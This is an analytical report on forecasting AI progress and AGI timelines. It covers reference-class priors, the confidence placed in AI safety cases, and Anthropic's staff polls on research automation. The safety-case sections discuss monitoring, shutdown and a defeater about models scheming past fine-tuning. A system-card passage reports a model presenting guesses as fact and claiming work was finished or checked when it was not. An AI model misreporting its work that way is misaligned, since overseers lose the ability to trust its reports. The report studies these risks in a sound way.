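Models may also have learned errors from human writing. Before ChatGPT's release, the community's average errors in five subject areas already correlated with the models' at 0.87. The correlation disappeared afterwards, but with only five subject areas the change could easily be chance. If models did learn these errors from people, a forecaster who checks an opinion against a model may just get an answer that repeats a common human mistake.

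### Models' forecasts of AI progress

A model trained before a burst of progress might extrapolate the older, slower trend and understate what comes next. No good test of this exists yet. The closest is by Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, who asked six models to date scientific advances announced between January 2024 and March 2026. About a quarter of the advances in the collection were in AI. On advances from after their training data ended, all six models gave dates that were too late on average:

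| Model | End of training data | Average error (months late) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 35.9 |
| Llama 3.3 | December 2023 | 4.9 |
| GPT-OSS | June 2024 | 25.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | July 2024 | 15.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | January 2025 | 12.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | 9.5 |

Apart from Llama 3.3, models with more recent training data made forecasts that were less late. This is consistent with old data making models too cautious, but the models also differ in ability and answered questions about different sets of advances. The averages cover all eight scientific fields. Wu and colleagues do not report how late the forecasts were for AI alone, but they do report that the models dated AI advances more accurately than advances in most other fields.

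The test would also make a well-calibrated forecaster's predictions look too late, because it includes only advances that had happened by March 2026. Suppose an advance is equally likely to arrive in any year from 2025 to 2029, and a model sensibly answers 2027. The answer counts as two years late if the advance arrives in 2025, but the test excludes the advance if it arrives in 2029, when the answer would have been two years early.

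One of the study's questions was when the best AI score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use, would reach 83 per cent. The best score was 79.6 per cent in April 2026 and reached 83 in May, earlier than any of the models had predicted. But because this happened within a month, the models had almost no room to guess too early.

People predicted 100 AI advances more accurately than GPT-4o when both had the same background documents. They correctly predicted whether an advance would happen 73 per cent of the time, compared with 52.5 per cent for the model, and their predicted dates were closer to the actual ones. However, many of the events had already happened when the participants answered. They skipped any they recognised, but some may have remembered more than they realised.

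On the technology questions in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, by contrast, the three models gave "yes" a probability about 25 percentage points too high on average. There were only 24 such questions, and not all were about AI, so they are weak evidence of whether models overstate AI progress.

Forecasts of a score on a fixed future date make a fairer test, because they can miss in either direction and the answer cannot be in the training data. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) identifies the presence of answers in training data as a recurring problem in tests on past events. Wu and colleagues collected forecasts of this kind in April 2026, when the best score without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, was 56.8 per cent. The six models forecast a best score of between 59 and 68 per cent by October.

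Researchers could isolate the effect of old training data by asking one model many questions about AI capabilities twice, once with a summary of recent results and once without. If only the forecasts made without the summary were too low, outdated knowledge would be the likely cause. If both sets were too low by the same amount, the model would be too cautious even with the latest results.

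## What reference classes say about AI timelines

An outside view is a forecast based on the record of a reference class, while an inside view is based on the particulars of the case. The most detailed outside view of AGI gives about an 8 per cent chance that it arrives by 2036. The AI Futures Project, which reasons mainly from recent measurements of AI, gives roughly even odds of something more capable than that before 2028. Outside views of AGI also differ greatly from one another, because forecasters disagree about which past cases are comparable.

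### The outside-view argument

Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo introduced the terms "inside view" and "outside view" in a 1993 paper on why people take risks they misjudge. Their main example was a team, including Kahneman, that was writing a high-school course on judgement and decision-making. Members' estimates of the time remaining ranged from 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked one of them, an expert on curricula, how similar teams had fared. He said that about 40 per cent had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years, but he had not used this knowledge in his own estimate. The team finished about eight years later.

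Applied to AGI, the argument has four premises:

1. People who forecast from the particulars of a case tend to misjudge it.
2. Comparable past cases exist.
3. Forecasters know how often, or how quickly, those cases succeeded.
4. AGI does not differ from them in a way that would change the result.

If all four hold, a forecast of AGI should start from the frequency in past cases and stay close to it.

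The best evidence for the first premise comes from experiments on everyday plans. Eliezer Yudkowsky describes several in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010). People who had planned their Christmas shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while those who had only named a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before, on average. Japanese students expected to finish essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before, although they said they usually finished such work one day before the deadline. In the Good Judgment Project's tournaments, about an hour of training improved accuracy by 6 to 11 per cent, but the training covered other techniques as well as comparison classes.

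The shoppers and students were too optimistic about their own work. AI company leaders also forecast their own work, and they have tended to deliver later than they promised. Survey panels forecast other people's work, and on AI benchmarks they have mostly underestimated progress. Adjusting for the usual delays would have improved the leaders' forecasts and made the panels' worse. The first premise may therefore be true of AI without showing which way to correct a forecast. The other three premises depend on the choice of reference class.

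### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Each year this person learns only how much time, labour and computing power has gone into AI, and whether AGI exists yet. Davidson asked what chance they should give to AGI by a certain date, defining AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

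The simplest answer uses a rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. The rule treats each year of research as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assumes that before the first trial every chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. This gives a 50 per cent chance of AGI in the first year and a 91 per cent chance within the first ten. Even after 64 years of failure, it gives a 20 per cent chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036. Davidson considers this too high, because the rule ignores the common knowledge that ambitious projects rarely succeed in their first year.

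Davidson therefore replaces the even odds with a much lower first-trial probability, p. In the version Davidson prefers, the chance of success in the next year after n years of failure is 1/(1/p + n). If p is 1/300 and n is 70, as it will be at the end of 2026, the chance for 2027 is 1/370. The chance that ten more years all fail is

369/370 × 370/371 × … × 378/379 = 369/379

because each numerator cancels the denominator before it. That leaves a 10/379, or 2.6 per cent, chance of AGI by the end of 2036. In general, the chance of success within the next m years is

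m/(1/p − 1 + n + m)

The result depends mostly on p, which Davidson bases on several reference classes. The last two columns below apply the formula from the end of 2020 and the end of 2026:

| p | Basis | By 2036, from 2020 | By 2036, from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | Technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build, read optimistically | 12% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | Upper limit: fields were pursuing about ten transformative technologies in 2020, and fewer than one in twenty should arrive within a decade | 8.9% | 5.6% |
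| 1/130 | Upper limit: history contains perhaps two developments that transformed work and society as much | 7.7% | 4.8% |
| 1/170 | Yearly rate at which notable mathematical conjectures are resolved | 6.4% | 4.0% |
| 1/300 | Technologies that a field set out to build, read cautiously | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/3,000 | Lower limit from the same class | 0.5% | 0.3% |

Davidson calls all these arguments weak. In Davidson's view, the most relevant class is technologies that a serious field set out to build. Its 11 examples took a median of 75 years, but the class includes only successes, which the cautious reading tries to allow for. The data are best for mathematical conjectures, although these have the least in common with AGI. The rate at which they were resolved also comes from the period before 2026, when AI began to solve famous problems itself.

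Seventy years without AGI are only slight evidence against it. If the yearly chance started at 1/300, those years lower it to 1/370. The model gives a very low probability of AGI in the coming decade only for someone who would have expected in 1956 that it would take many centuries.

One objection to the model is that research does not consist of identical trials. A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of the model, argued that a "first trial" is too vague an event to have a sensible probability, and that this makes the approach useless. Davidson replies that the trials are a way to spread belief over time, and that the choice of inputs matters more than the use of trials. To check this, Davidson simulated a version in which AGI requires several steps in sequence. Its yearly chance of success started much lower, but after about 50 years it was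 within a factor of two of the original. The comparison assumed that both versions give AGI the same chance in its first century and that no one knows how many steps remain.

### Counting computing power instead of years

A calendar year is an odd unit of effort, because the field spent far more in 2020 than in 1960. Davidson's alternative counts each 1 per cent increase in the computing power used to develop the largest AI system as a trial. The calculation runs as follows:

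1. The starting point is the computing power that one dollar bought in 1956. By 2020, prices had fallen by 11 powers of ten and the largest training run, for OpenAI's GPT-3, had cost about $4.6 million. Together these amount to about 17.7 powers of ten, or 4,090 increases of 1 per cent.
2. Davidson expected prices to fall by another two powers of ten by 2036. If the largest run then cost $100 million, about 770 more trials would take place. If it cost $100 billion, there would be about 1,470.
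3. The first-trial probability must shrink to match the smaller unit. Davidson assumes that the number of researchers in a typical field grows by 4.3 per cent a year, and that one doubling of total research effort is worth about five doublings of computing power. A p of 1/300 per year then becomes about 1/6,330 per trial.

The formula gives 770/(6,329 + 4,090 + 770), or about 7 per cent, for the cheaper run and about 12 per cent for the more expensive one, compared with 4.2 per cent from counting years. The estimates are higher because computing power has grown so quickly. The years from 2020 to 2036 are about 5 per cent of the 299 years needed to reach even odds in the calendar version. Measured in computing power, the same period covers 12 to 23 per cent of the distance to even odds.

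Davidson gets higher figures by setting p in other ways, such as from estimates of the computation in a human childhood or in the whole of evolution, and by starting the count around 2000, when computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable. Davidson's central estimate for this kind of trial is 15 per cent by 2036. Counting researchers' labour instead gives 8 per cent. The overall estimate combines the three units and allows a 10 per cent initial chance that AGI is impossible. It gives 8 per cent by 2036, with a range of 1 to 18 per cent, and 20 per cent by 2100.

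The assumption of a $100 million run in 2036 was meant to be conservative, but it was far too low, since developers have already spent more than $1 billion on a single model. Faster spending raises the estimate only through future increases in computing power, because each past increase that did not produce AGI counts as another failure.

### Past predictions of AI

Critics of short timelines often point out that people have predicted AGI since the 1950s and have always been wrong. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions and found that more than a third placed AGI 15 to 25 years after the prediction. They also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, but Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group, later traced that result to a spreadsheet error, which Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged. The error does not affect their finding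 that predictions cluster 15 to 25 years out.

A long list of such failures is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose someone had predicted every year since 1956 that AGI was 20 years away. By the end of 2026, the 51 forecasts made through 2006 would all have failed, whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2130. All 51 failures reflect the single fact that AGI has not arrived yet, which Davidson's model already includes.

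The clustering of forecasts around 20 years away is better evidence about forecasters than about when AGI will arrive. Twenty years may be a comfortable answer for people who don't know, because it is soon enough to matter and too distant to embarrass them. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's medians of 2047 and 2050, which are conditional on AGI arriving this century, are 21 and 24 years ahead. But if forecasters always placed AGI the same number of years away, their predicted dates would move a year later every year. Instead, AI researchers' predicted dates moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Sarma and colleagues report that, on Metaculus, the expected wait for systems that pass set tests of general ability has fallen from about 50 years to about five.

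Past AI forecasts may have a poor record partly because their targets were vague. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) agrees that most were not very effective, and notes that most concerned machine intelligence in general, which has no agreed measure. It gives chess as an exception. In their 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the world champion in 1997. One success that people remember does not establish a success rate, but it suggests that forecasts of measured abilities belong in a different reference class from forecasts of AGI.

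Probabilistic forecasts are also hard to classify as hits or failures. In *AI #194* (2026), the blogger thezvi expects critics to treat an uneventful 2027 as discrediting everyone who thought AI might transform the world that year. A forecaster who gave such a transformation a 50 per cent chance should lose some credibility, but much less than one who said it was certain.

### Other technologies

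Long-range technology forecasts have a better record than AGI predictions. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. Richard Albright later had a group of judges assess the list, and they considered fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, but about 80 per cent of those on computers and communications. Albright attributed the difference to steady trends in the cost and performance of electronics, which Kahn and Wiener could extend. A forecaster who classes AGI with technologies in general would therefore expect a confident prediction to fail more often than not, while one who classes it with computing technologies would expect the prediction to succeed. However, the 1964 RAND panel's forecasts about computers were decades too early, which is a reason for caution about using the computing class.

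Forecasts of energy costs suggest that experts can badly underestimate how fast a technology will improve. Rupert Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of how quickly the cost of solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6 per cent a year and none exceeded 6 per cent, but the actual figure was 15 per cent. Over ten years, costs would fall by 23 per cent at the average projected rate and by 80 per cent at the actual rate. Jing Meng and colleagues compared expert forecasts for six energy technologies with simple extrapolations from past costs or past production. The extrapolations were closer to actual 2019 costs, though nearly all forecasts of both kinds were too pessimistic.

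If AI resembles solar power, forecasters should extrapolate its trends and expect even those forecasts to put milestones too late. But no one knew in 1990 which technologies would become cheap so quickly, so a class of "fast-improving technologies" contains only those already known to have improved fast. Renewable hydrogen would have looked like a reasonable candidate in 2022, when forecasters expected its cost to fall much further than it did. AI fits the class better because it has already improved rapidly, but its past progress does not show how long the improvement will last.

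The slow spread of general-purpose technologies suggests later dates, but for the widespread use of AI rather than its invention. Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power stations in 1882. According to the economic historian Paul David, electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900, and about half around 1920. The largest gains came only after owners had redesigned their factories around many small motors instead of one central steam engine. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI mainly to electricity and the internet, and argues that where safety is critical, the use of AI lags decades behind its invention.

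### Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's position

More recently, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) took a similar view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they expect its effects on society to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by what AI can do. They also argue that institutions provide stability but need serious reform, and that defences against AI's risks should centre on making society resilient, with alignment as only one part.

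Kapoor and his co-authors place their position on a chart with two axes, one for how seriously people take AI's potential and one for how seriously they take the bottlenecks to its use. Many AI executives take only the potential seriously, as do some of the industry's harshest critics, who concentrate on slowing AI down. Others take only the bottlenecks seriously and want AI to fit existing professions and rules. In medicine, for example, an enthusiast expects AI to cure nearly all diseases soon, and a sceptic answers that clinical trials take years. They agree with the sceptic about the trials, then ask how regulators could make drug testing faster.

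Kapoor and colleagues doubt very short timelines for a separate reason. Many such forecasts depend on AI automating AI research, and most tests of this use tasks whose results a computer can check. The researchers see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on these tasks and on open-ended ones. In their first trials, AI agents wrote research papers, which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected. This is direct evidence about current systems, but later ones may do better, since AI has quickly mastered other tests that once looked far out of reach. The researchers plan to repeat the trials with newer models.

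The comparison with electricity supports their claim about effects much better than any claim about when AGI will exist. Factory owners' slowness to install motors did not stop engineers from building better ones. Other software companies have similarly lagged behind Anthropic in adopting AI coding tools. The comparison is weakest on the fourth premise of the outside-view argument. Electric motors could not redesign factories, whereas a sufficiently capable AI could do much of the work of reorganising a firm, though it could not as easily shorten a clinical trial that must follow patients for five years.

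### Choosing the class to suit the conclusion

Forecasters have argued for two decades about whether AGI has a usable reference class. In a 2005 email exchange, Yudkowsky said that an outside view requires nearly interchangeable cases, and that AGI has none. The economist Robin Hanson replied that one could look at all the events that people had predicted and called unprecedented, and count how many happened. Yudkowsky objected that Hanson had a good idea what the count would show before he chose the class. Hanson answered in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005) that inside views are so often bad that even a crude outside view is usually an improvement, much as simple linear formulas often beat expert intuition.

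Hanson's preferred reference class is the few occasions on which growth suddenly sped up. It is a good test of this because it does not favour caution. By his figures, animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the human population doubled every 230,000 years under hunting and every 860 years under farming, and the industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. He extrapolates that the next era's economy will double every week or two. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he suggests that machine intelligence could start such an era and that it may be close.

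Yudkowsky calls the resulting disputes "reference class tennis". One blogger had classed the prediction of superhuman AI with beliefs in a coming new world, which had an alleged success rate of zero. Yudkowsky could answer with a class containing the origin of life and the origin of human intelligence, after which nothing went on as before. Whatever happens, people can later say that the class that matched the outcome was the right one. He would rather reason about causes and make vaguer predictions. *The Weak Inside View* defends this approach, but the approach yields only an undated prediction that progress will speed up, so it cannot replace a reference class for someone who needs a timeline.

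Yudkowsky also offers a usable standard, which is that a class justifies an outside view if the new case differs from the past cases no more than they differ from each other. The students' essays meet this standard, but AGI differs from farming far more than one essay differs from another. However, a class can meet the standard simply by being varied. Farming and animal brains also have little in common, as do the ambitious technologies on Davidson's list. A varied class supports only a loose estimate, which is why Davidson's most relevant class allows values of p that differ by a factor of 60.

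The choice of reference class can change a forecast as much within a single model. If p is 1/50 and the count of failures starts in 2000, Davidson's formula gives a 19 per cent chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036. If the count starts in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to automate their work, the chance is 0.2 per cent. The choice is open to argument, but it need not be arbitrary. Davidson rejects the second figure because a year in ancient times brought far less technological progress than a modern one. Weighting each year by progress, growth or population gives a chance of between 1 and 7 per cent for any reasonable p.

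In *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), Kokotajlo complained more broadly that people used the term for trend extrapolation, deference to surveys, intuitive corrections for bias, and the feeling that an idea sounded like science fiction. Some called Cotra's bio anchors model an outside view and others an inside view. It seemed to him that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class, yet all of them gained prestige from the experiments on planning. He recommended dropping the term and naming the method instead.

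A later reviewer of the post replied that misuse is a poor reason to abandon a useful word, and that asking people what they mean would be enough. Another reader kept using both terms because there is a real difference between looking for patterns and reasoning about mechanisms. A stronger reply, in a comment on *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* apparently by Hanson, is that anyone can dismiss an outside view as a surface similarity and claim that a detailed analysis uses more information, but most detailed analyses are no more accurate. Hanson proposes comparing the track records of the concepts each side relies on. For AI, that would mean checking how well each reference class would have predicted milestones that forecasters did not use in choosing it.

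### Outside views and trends since 2020

For measurable abilities, trends have been a better guide than reference classes since 2020, because benchmark forecasters usually erred by expecting progress to slow. But forecasters have some of the same freedom in choosing a trend as in choosing a reference class, as Cotra's low estimate of algorithmic progress shows.

Forecasts of AI's effects on society based on earlier general-purpose technologies have been more accurate for output and employment, which have changed little so far, than for AI companies' revenue.

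No one can yet say which approach is better for AGI. Sarma and colleagues note that central estimates from prediction markets and from models based on computing power have moved from mid-century to the 2030s. They consider the shift stronger evidence because it appears across methods they treat as independent. But the people behind these methods read each other's forecasts, and a move towards earlier dates shows only that forecasters have changed their minds.

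Davidson's model is especially hard to score because it gives no probability to anything short of AGI. The calendar version counts each year without AGI as a failure, so its probability of AGI by 2036 fell from 4.2 to 2.6 per cent between 2020 and 2026, even though AI went from GPT-3 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in that time. Davidson intended the result as a starting point for people to update with other evidence, and acknowledged that the model ignores how close AI is to AGI. In 2021 Davidson thought this weakness made the model's near-term estimates too high, but it now probably makes them too low.

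Bayes' rule shows how strong the missing evidence would have to be. A probability of 2.6 per cent is odds of about 1 to 37. If the progress since 2020 was ten times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2036 as in one where it does not, the odds become 10 to 37, or a 21 per cent chance. That is close to the roughly 20 per cent that the panel's experts gave for 2039. If the progress was 40 times as likely, the chance is 52 per cent. Someone who accepts Davidson's starting point and still expects AGI within a few years must believe that recent progress is very strong evidence, and others can ask them which results would have been so unlikely if AGI were not that close.

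## How confidence in an AI safety case is estimated

Reviewers who accept a safety case are making a group forecast. They judge that each of its claims will hold once the system is in use, and some of those claims are predictions, such as one about how quickly a company would shut the system down in an emergency.

### Claims, evidence and doubts

A safety case is structured as a tree, with a broad claim at the top, narrower claims that together imply it below, and evidence, such as test results, at the bottom. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a case for the claim that deploying an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Each step in such a case needs a side-claim, an assumption that makes the step valid. For example, treating a successful shutdown drill as evidence that the company would shut the system down within a day assumes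 that the drill was realistic.

Defeaters are specific doubts that would undermine a step, and they can be about the claim, the evidence or the link between them. If the company took three days to shut down an earlier system, that would rebut the claim. Unreliable records of the drill would undermine the evidence. If staff knew the drill was coming, that would undercut the inference from the drill to a real emergency.

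Barrett and colleagues use a method by safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, which requires reviewers to resolve every defeater or accept it as a minor remaining doubt. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) allows the claim to be absolute and treats confidence as a separate estimate of how likely the claim is to be true. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a weather forecast. If a forecaster predicts sun all day, and such predictions have been right 19 times out of 20, people can be 95 per cent confident in it.

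A claim can also include a probability. Suppose the conclusion of a safety case is that the annual chance of a catastrophic cyberattack is 1 per cent. Reviewers are 90 per cent confident in the argument, and the chance is 20 per cent if the argument is wrong. The overall annual risk is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9 per cent. Most of that risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong, so a decision-maker who looked only at the 1 per cent would underestimate the danger.

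### Multiplying and adding doubts

Barrett and colleagues worked through a small, hypothetical part of the cyber case. It claims that the company would detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days, because:

1. Monitoring detects any new type of attack within one day.
2. The company updates the safety case within five days of detection.
3. It takes the system offline within one day of learning that the main safety claim no longer holds.

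Each of these claims has one piece of evidence and one side-claim. Another side-claim is that the three activities follow one another without delay. The argument depends on all seven of these components.

If the components are independent, confidence in the whole is the product of the confidence in each. With seven components, 95 per cent confidence in the whole requires about 99.3 per cent confidence in each, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. If reviewers are 90 per cent sure of each, their confidence in the whole is 0.9⁷, or about 48 per cent. A complete safety case has many more components, and with 50, each would need about 99.9 per cent for the whole to reach 95 per cent.

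The alternative is to add up the doubts. Seven doubts of 10 per cent come to 70 per cent, so confidence is at least 30 per cent. This lower limit holds however the components are related, because the chance that at least one fails cannot exceed the sum of their individual chances. The sum is exact only when no two components can fail together. Barrett and colleagues mistakenly say it is exact when the doubts are independent, but seven independent doubts of 10 per cent give a 52 per cent chance of at least one failure, not 70.

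In practice, the components are likely to fail together. Barrett and colleagues point out that the same people and budget may support monitoring, updating and shutdown. If all seven components always held or failed together, confidence would be 90 per cent, so multiplying their probabilities can greatly understate confidence in a sound argument.

Errors that the evaluators share are a different problem and can make a weak argument look strong. Suppose they rate each of seven components at 99.3 per cent when the right figure is 95 per cent. They will calculate 95 per cent confidence in the whole argument, but the correct figure is 0.95⁷, or about 70 per cent. Adding up the doubts doesn't correct this, because it starts from the same estimates.

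The chance that all the evaluators share a misunderstanding also limits how much confidence any calculation can justify. If there is a 10 per cent chance that they have all misjudged how attackers would use the system in a way that invalidates the safety argument, confidence in that argument cannot exceed 90 per cent.

Barrett and colleagues suggest that several different arguments for the same claim could raise confidence in it. If two arguments each have an 80 per cent chance of being sound, and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one is sound is 96 per cent. If their failures have a correlation of 0.5, the chance falls to 88 per cent. Dependence of this kind lowers confidence when one sound argument is enough, although it raises confidence when every component of a case must hold.

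Many safety engineers distrust such calculations. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed numerical methods negatively and one viewed them positively. One problem is that a more thorough case can score worse, because every added claim brings some doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby let reviewers adjust for this by hand, and recommend using the results to compare arguments rather than as absolute probabilities.

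### A Delphi panel of language models

Some of these calculations need probabilities for future events, such as whether executives would really order a costly shutdown. Barrett and colleagues tried to get them from a Delphi panel of 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They spread 40 expert roles among the copies, including a macroeconomist and a technology futurist. The procedure was as follows:

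1. Each copy gave a probability, at a high temperature setting.
2. If the standard deviation of the answers was below 10 percentage points, the panel stopped.
3. Otherwise, every copy saw a summary of the group's results and the individual answers, then answered again, for up to five rounds.
4. The final estimate was a weighted average, with more weight for copies whose answers had varied less between rounds.

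They first tested the panel on 100 resolved yes-or-no questions that Metaculus posted after the model's training data ended in October 2023. The panel was better calibrated than the Metaculus community, even though the community sometimes had more than six months of later information. But 100 questions is a small sample for measuring calibration, and calibration is only one part of accuracy. The panel also gave less extreme probabilities, which can improve calibration without adding information.

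Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel how likely each of eight defeaters in the cyber case was to hold:

| Defeater | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Attackers' own datasets undermine the evaluation | 73% |
| Cyber risks outpace monitoring | 71% |
| Serious attacks stay undisclosed | 69% |
| Combined test scores miss real abilities | 68% |
| Developers have incentives not to shut systems down | 67% |
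| Evaluators bias tasks under pressure | 66% |
| Developers cannot see how others enhance the model | 62% |
| Models scheme and bypass fine-tuning | 19% |

These figures apply to an unfinished template, and Barrett and colleagues expected further work to remove or reduce most of the doubts. One purpose of the estimates was to help developers decide which doubts to investigate first. But the ranking offers little guidance, because the top seven estimates are within 11 points of each other and each varied by 4 to 7 points when they repeated the procedure.

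This low variation shows only that the same model gives similar answers each time, though they took it as a sign of consistency and described the procedure as objective. Fortuna and Bertalanič's results suggest that 50 copies provide little more information than one independent estimator. Giving the copies different roles might make their errors less alike, but a model playing an economist still relies on what it learned in training.

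The model may give about 70 per cent to any doubt that sounds plausible. Researchers could check this by adding invented defeaters that experts consider baseless, or by asking about the opposite of each defeater. Some of the wording would also be hard to score. To judge whether "cyber risks outpace monitoring" has come true, researchers would first have to decide which risks count and how far monitoring must fall behind.

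Stopping when the answers agree makes the problem worse, because the copies can reach agreement by moving towards the average they have just seen. In the test, panels that disagreed more tended to be wrong more often (p = 0.053), so disagreement may be a useful warning that repeated rounds could remove. The weighting also favours copies that change their answers less. Taken literally, the formula gives infinite weight to a copy that never changes its answer, and it cannot produce any weights if the panel stops after one round.

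GPT-4o-mini is now far behind the best models, and a stronger or more varied panel might do better. Barrett and colleagues suggest mixing models with human experts. But even with a newer model, there would still be questions that can't be scored.

### Motivated reasoning and outside opponents

A developer that writes a safety case usually hopes to release the system, so Barrett and colleagues expect motivated reasoning, in which people look for support for the conclusion they want. Confirmation bias might lead a team to test a model on tasks that are unlikely to reveal its dangerous abilities. Overconfidence might lead the team to trust a test that has missed such abilities before, and groupthink might keep members from objecting. In Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research says that, without hard constraints, a company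 can easily persuade itself to cut safety work short to keep up with competitors.

Barrett and colleagues recommend setting people with opposite goals against each other, as in a trial. The team making the safety case first attacks its own argument. Colleagues who did not work on the case then look for flaws, and outside reviewers do the same. The team revises the case after each stage. Barrett and colleagues cite an outside review of a missile defence system that uncovered a risk of accidental launch. Someone involved credited the discovery partly to the reviewers having no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

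They argue that the two sides' biases largely cancel out, but this works only for biases that differ between the sides. Suppose the developer's motives make it understate a risk by 10 percentage points and the reviewers' motives make them overstate it by 10. If both also understate it by 5 points because they trust the same flawed research, the average is still 5 points too low. The comparison with a trial also leaves out the judge, who belongs to neither side. An AI company usually makes the final decision on its own safety case and controls most of the evidence.

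### Polling a company's own researchers

In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Crossing that threshold would have required a detailed case that the risks from a misaligned model were acceptable. Most of the automated tests could no longer rule this out because the model had done so well on them, so the decision rested mainly on a poll of 16 technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether it was more than 50 per cent likely that three months of improvements to the model's tools and supporting software could make it a drop-in replacement for such a researcher.

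Eleven people said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the five who had not said it was unlikely. Several of them had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with that view, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with help. Anthropic reported that all five had either been judging an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection, and it gave the final result as 0 out of 16.

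Three months later, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's risk report, which relied on the poll, did not adequately support its conclusion. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, one of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. An accurate result would have been 15 answers of "unlikely" and one unclear. METR also had several objections to the design:

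- The lowest answer available was "unlikely", which covered everything below 50 per cent.
- The survey's opening stated that it was a main input for ruling the threshold in or out, and one heading mentioned abilities "that we don't expect to see".
- Anthropic questioned only people whose answers implied a higher risk. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on them, but it received only summaries of the conversations.
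- Sixteen people is a small sample, and METR's research on programmers had made it doubt that people can judge AI's effect on their own work.

The 50 per cent cut-off is the most serious flaw. If all 16 people had thought there was a 40 per cent chance that the model could replace a researcher, the result would have been 0 out of 16, the same as if they had all thought the chance was 1 per cent. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1 per cent or letting people give any percentage. The selective follow-up could also have biased the count, because no one checked whether any of the 11 who answered "unlikely" had misread the question too.

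METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of the model causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It based this on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of such automation. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, was harsher. He accused Anthropic of "marking their own homework" and saw clear potential for groupthink and social pressure.

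Anthropic acknowledged that the model was in a grey area and prepared a report on the risk of sabotage as if the model had crossed the threshold. This reduced the harm a wrong answer could do. The company also disclosed that, under time pressure, it had used the model to debug the software that tested it. A fault in the model could therefore have affected the test results as well as the staff's impressions.

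In April, Anthropic polled 18 staff about a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50 per cent chance of doing so with three months of improvements. Unlike in the first poll, Anthropic did not follow up on the answers, though it suspected that doing so would have lowered the numbers. The initial answers to the two polls were similar, at 5 out of 16 and 5 out of 18, but the published result for the first was 0 out of 16 because it was taken after the follow-up.

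Anthropic said the new results were consistent with the model being unable to replace an entry-level researcher. The blogger Zvi objected that the company should have asked whether the results ruled out the model being able to replace one, which the results did not. However, Anthropic had since changed its threshold to replacing all its research scientists and engineers, or roughly doubling the pace of AI progress. A split vote on entry-level work is weak evidence that a model can do either.

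The poll was only a minor part of the April decision. Anthropic relied mainly on a qualitative judgement by its responsible scaling officer, who had talked to employees and observed their research. An officer can weigh evidence that a vote leaves out, but relying on one person makes influence highly centralised, and no one else's errors offset that person's own.

Employees' estimates of their own productivity could suggest a different conclusion from the poll. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that if AI let staff work four times as fast, AI progress would be about 1.75 times as fast, close to the doubling in Anthropic's threshold. Redwood thinks a fourfold gain is very unlikely, which is another reason to treat employees' estimates with caution.

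Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 bases the June decision mainly on the staff's daily use of the model, unpublished measures of how much AI was speeding up research, and a trend in test scores. A poll was not among the main grounds. The card adds that METR's outside testing supported the same conclusion. Anthropic also published mistakes from a sample of 886 everyday uses. In 41 of them the model had presented an unverified guess as fact, and in 16 it had reported work as finished or checked when it was not. Readers can assess these examples themselves, which they cannot do with a vote. But Anthropic gave no comparable count of human researchers' mistakes, so the sample does not show how far the model was below them.

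### How independent the outside evaluators are

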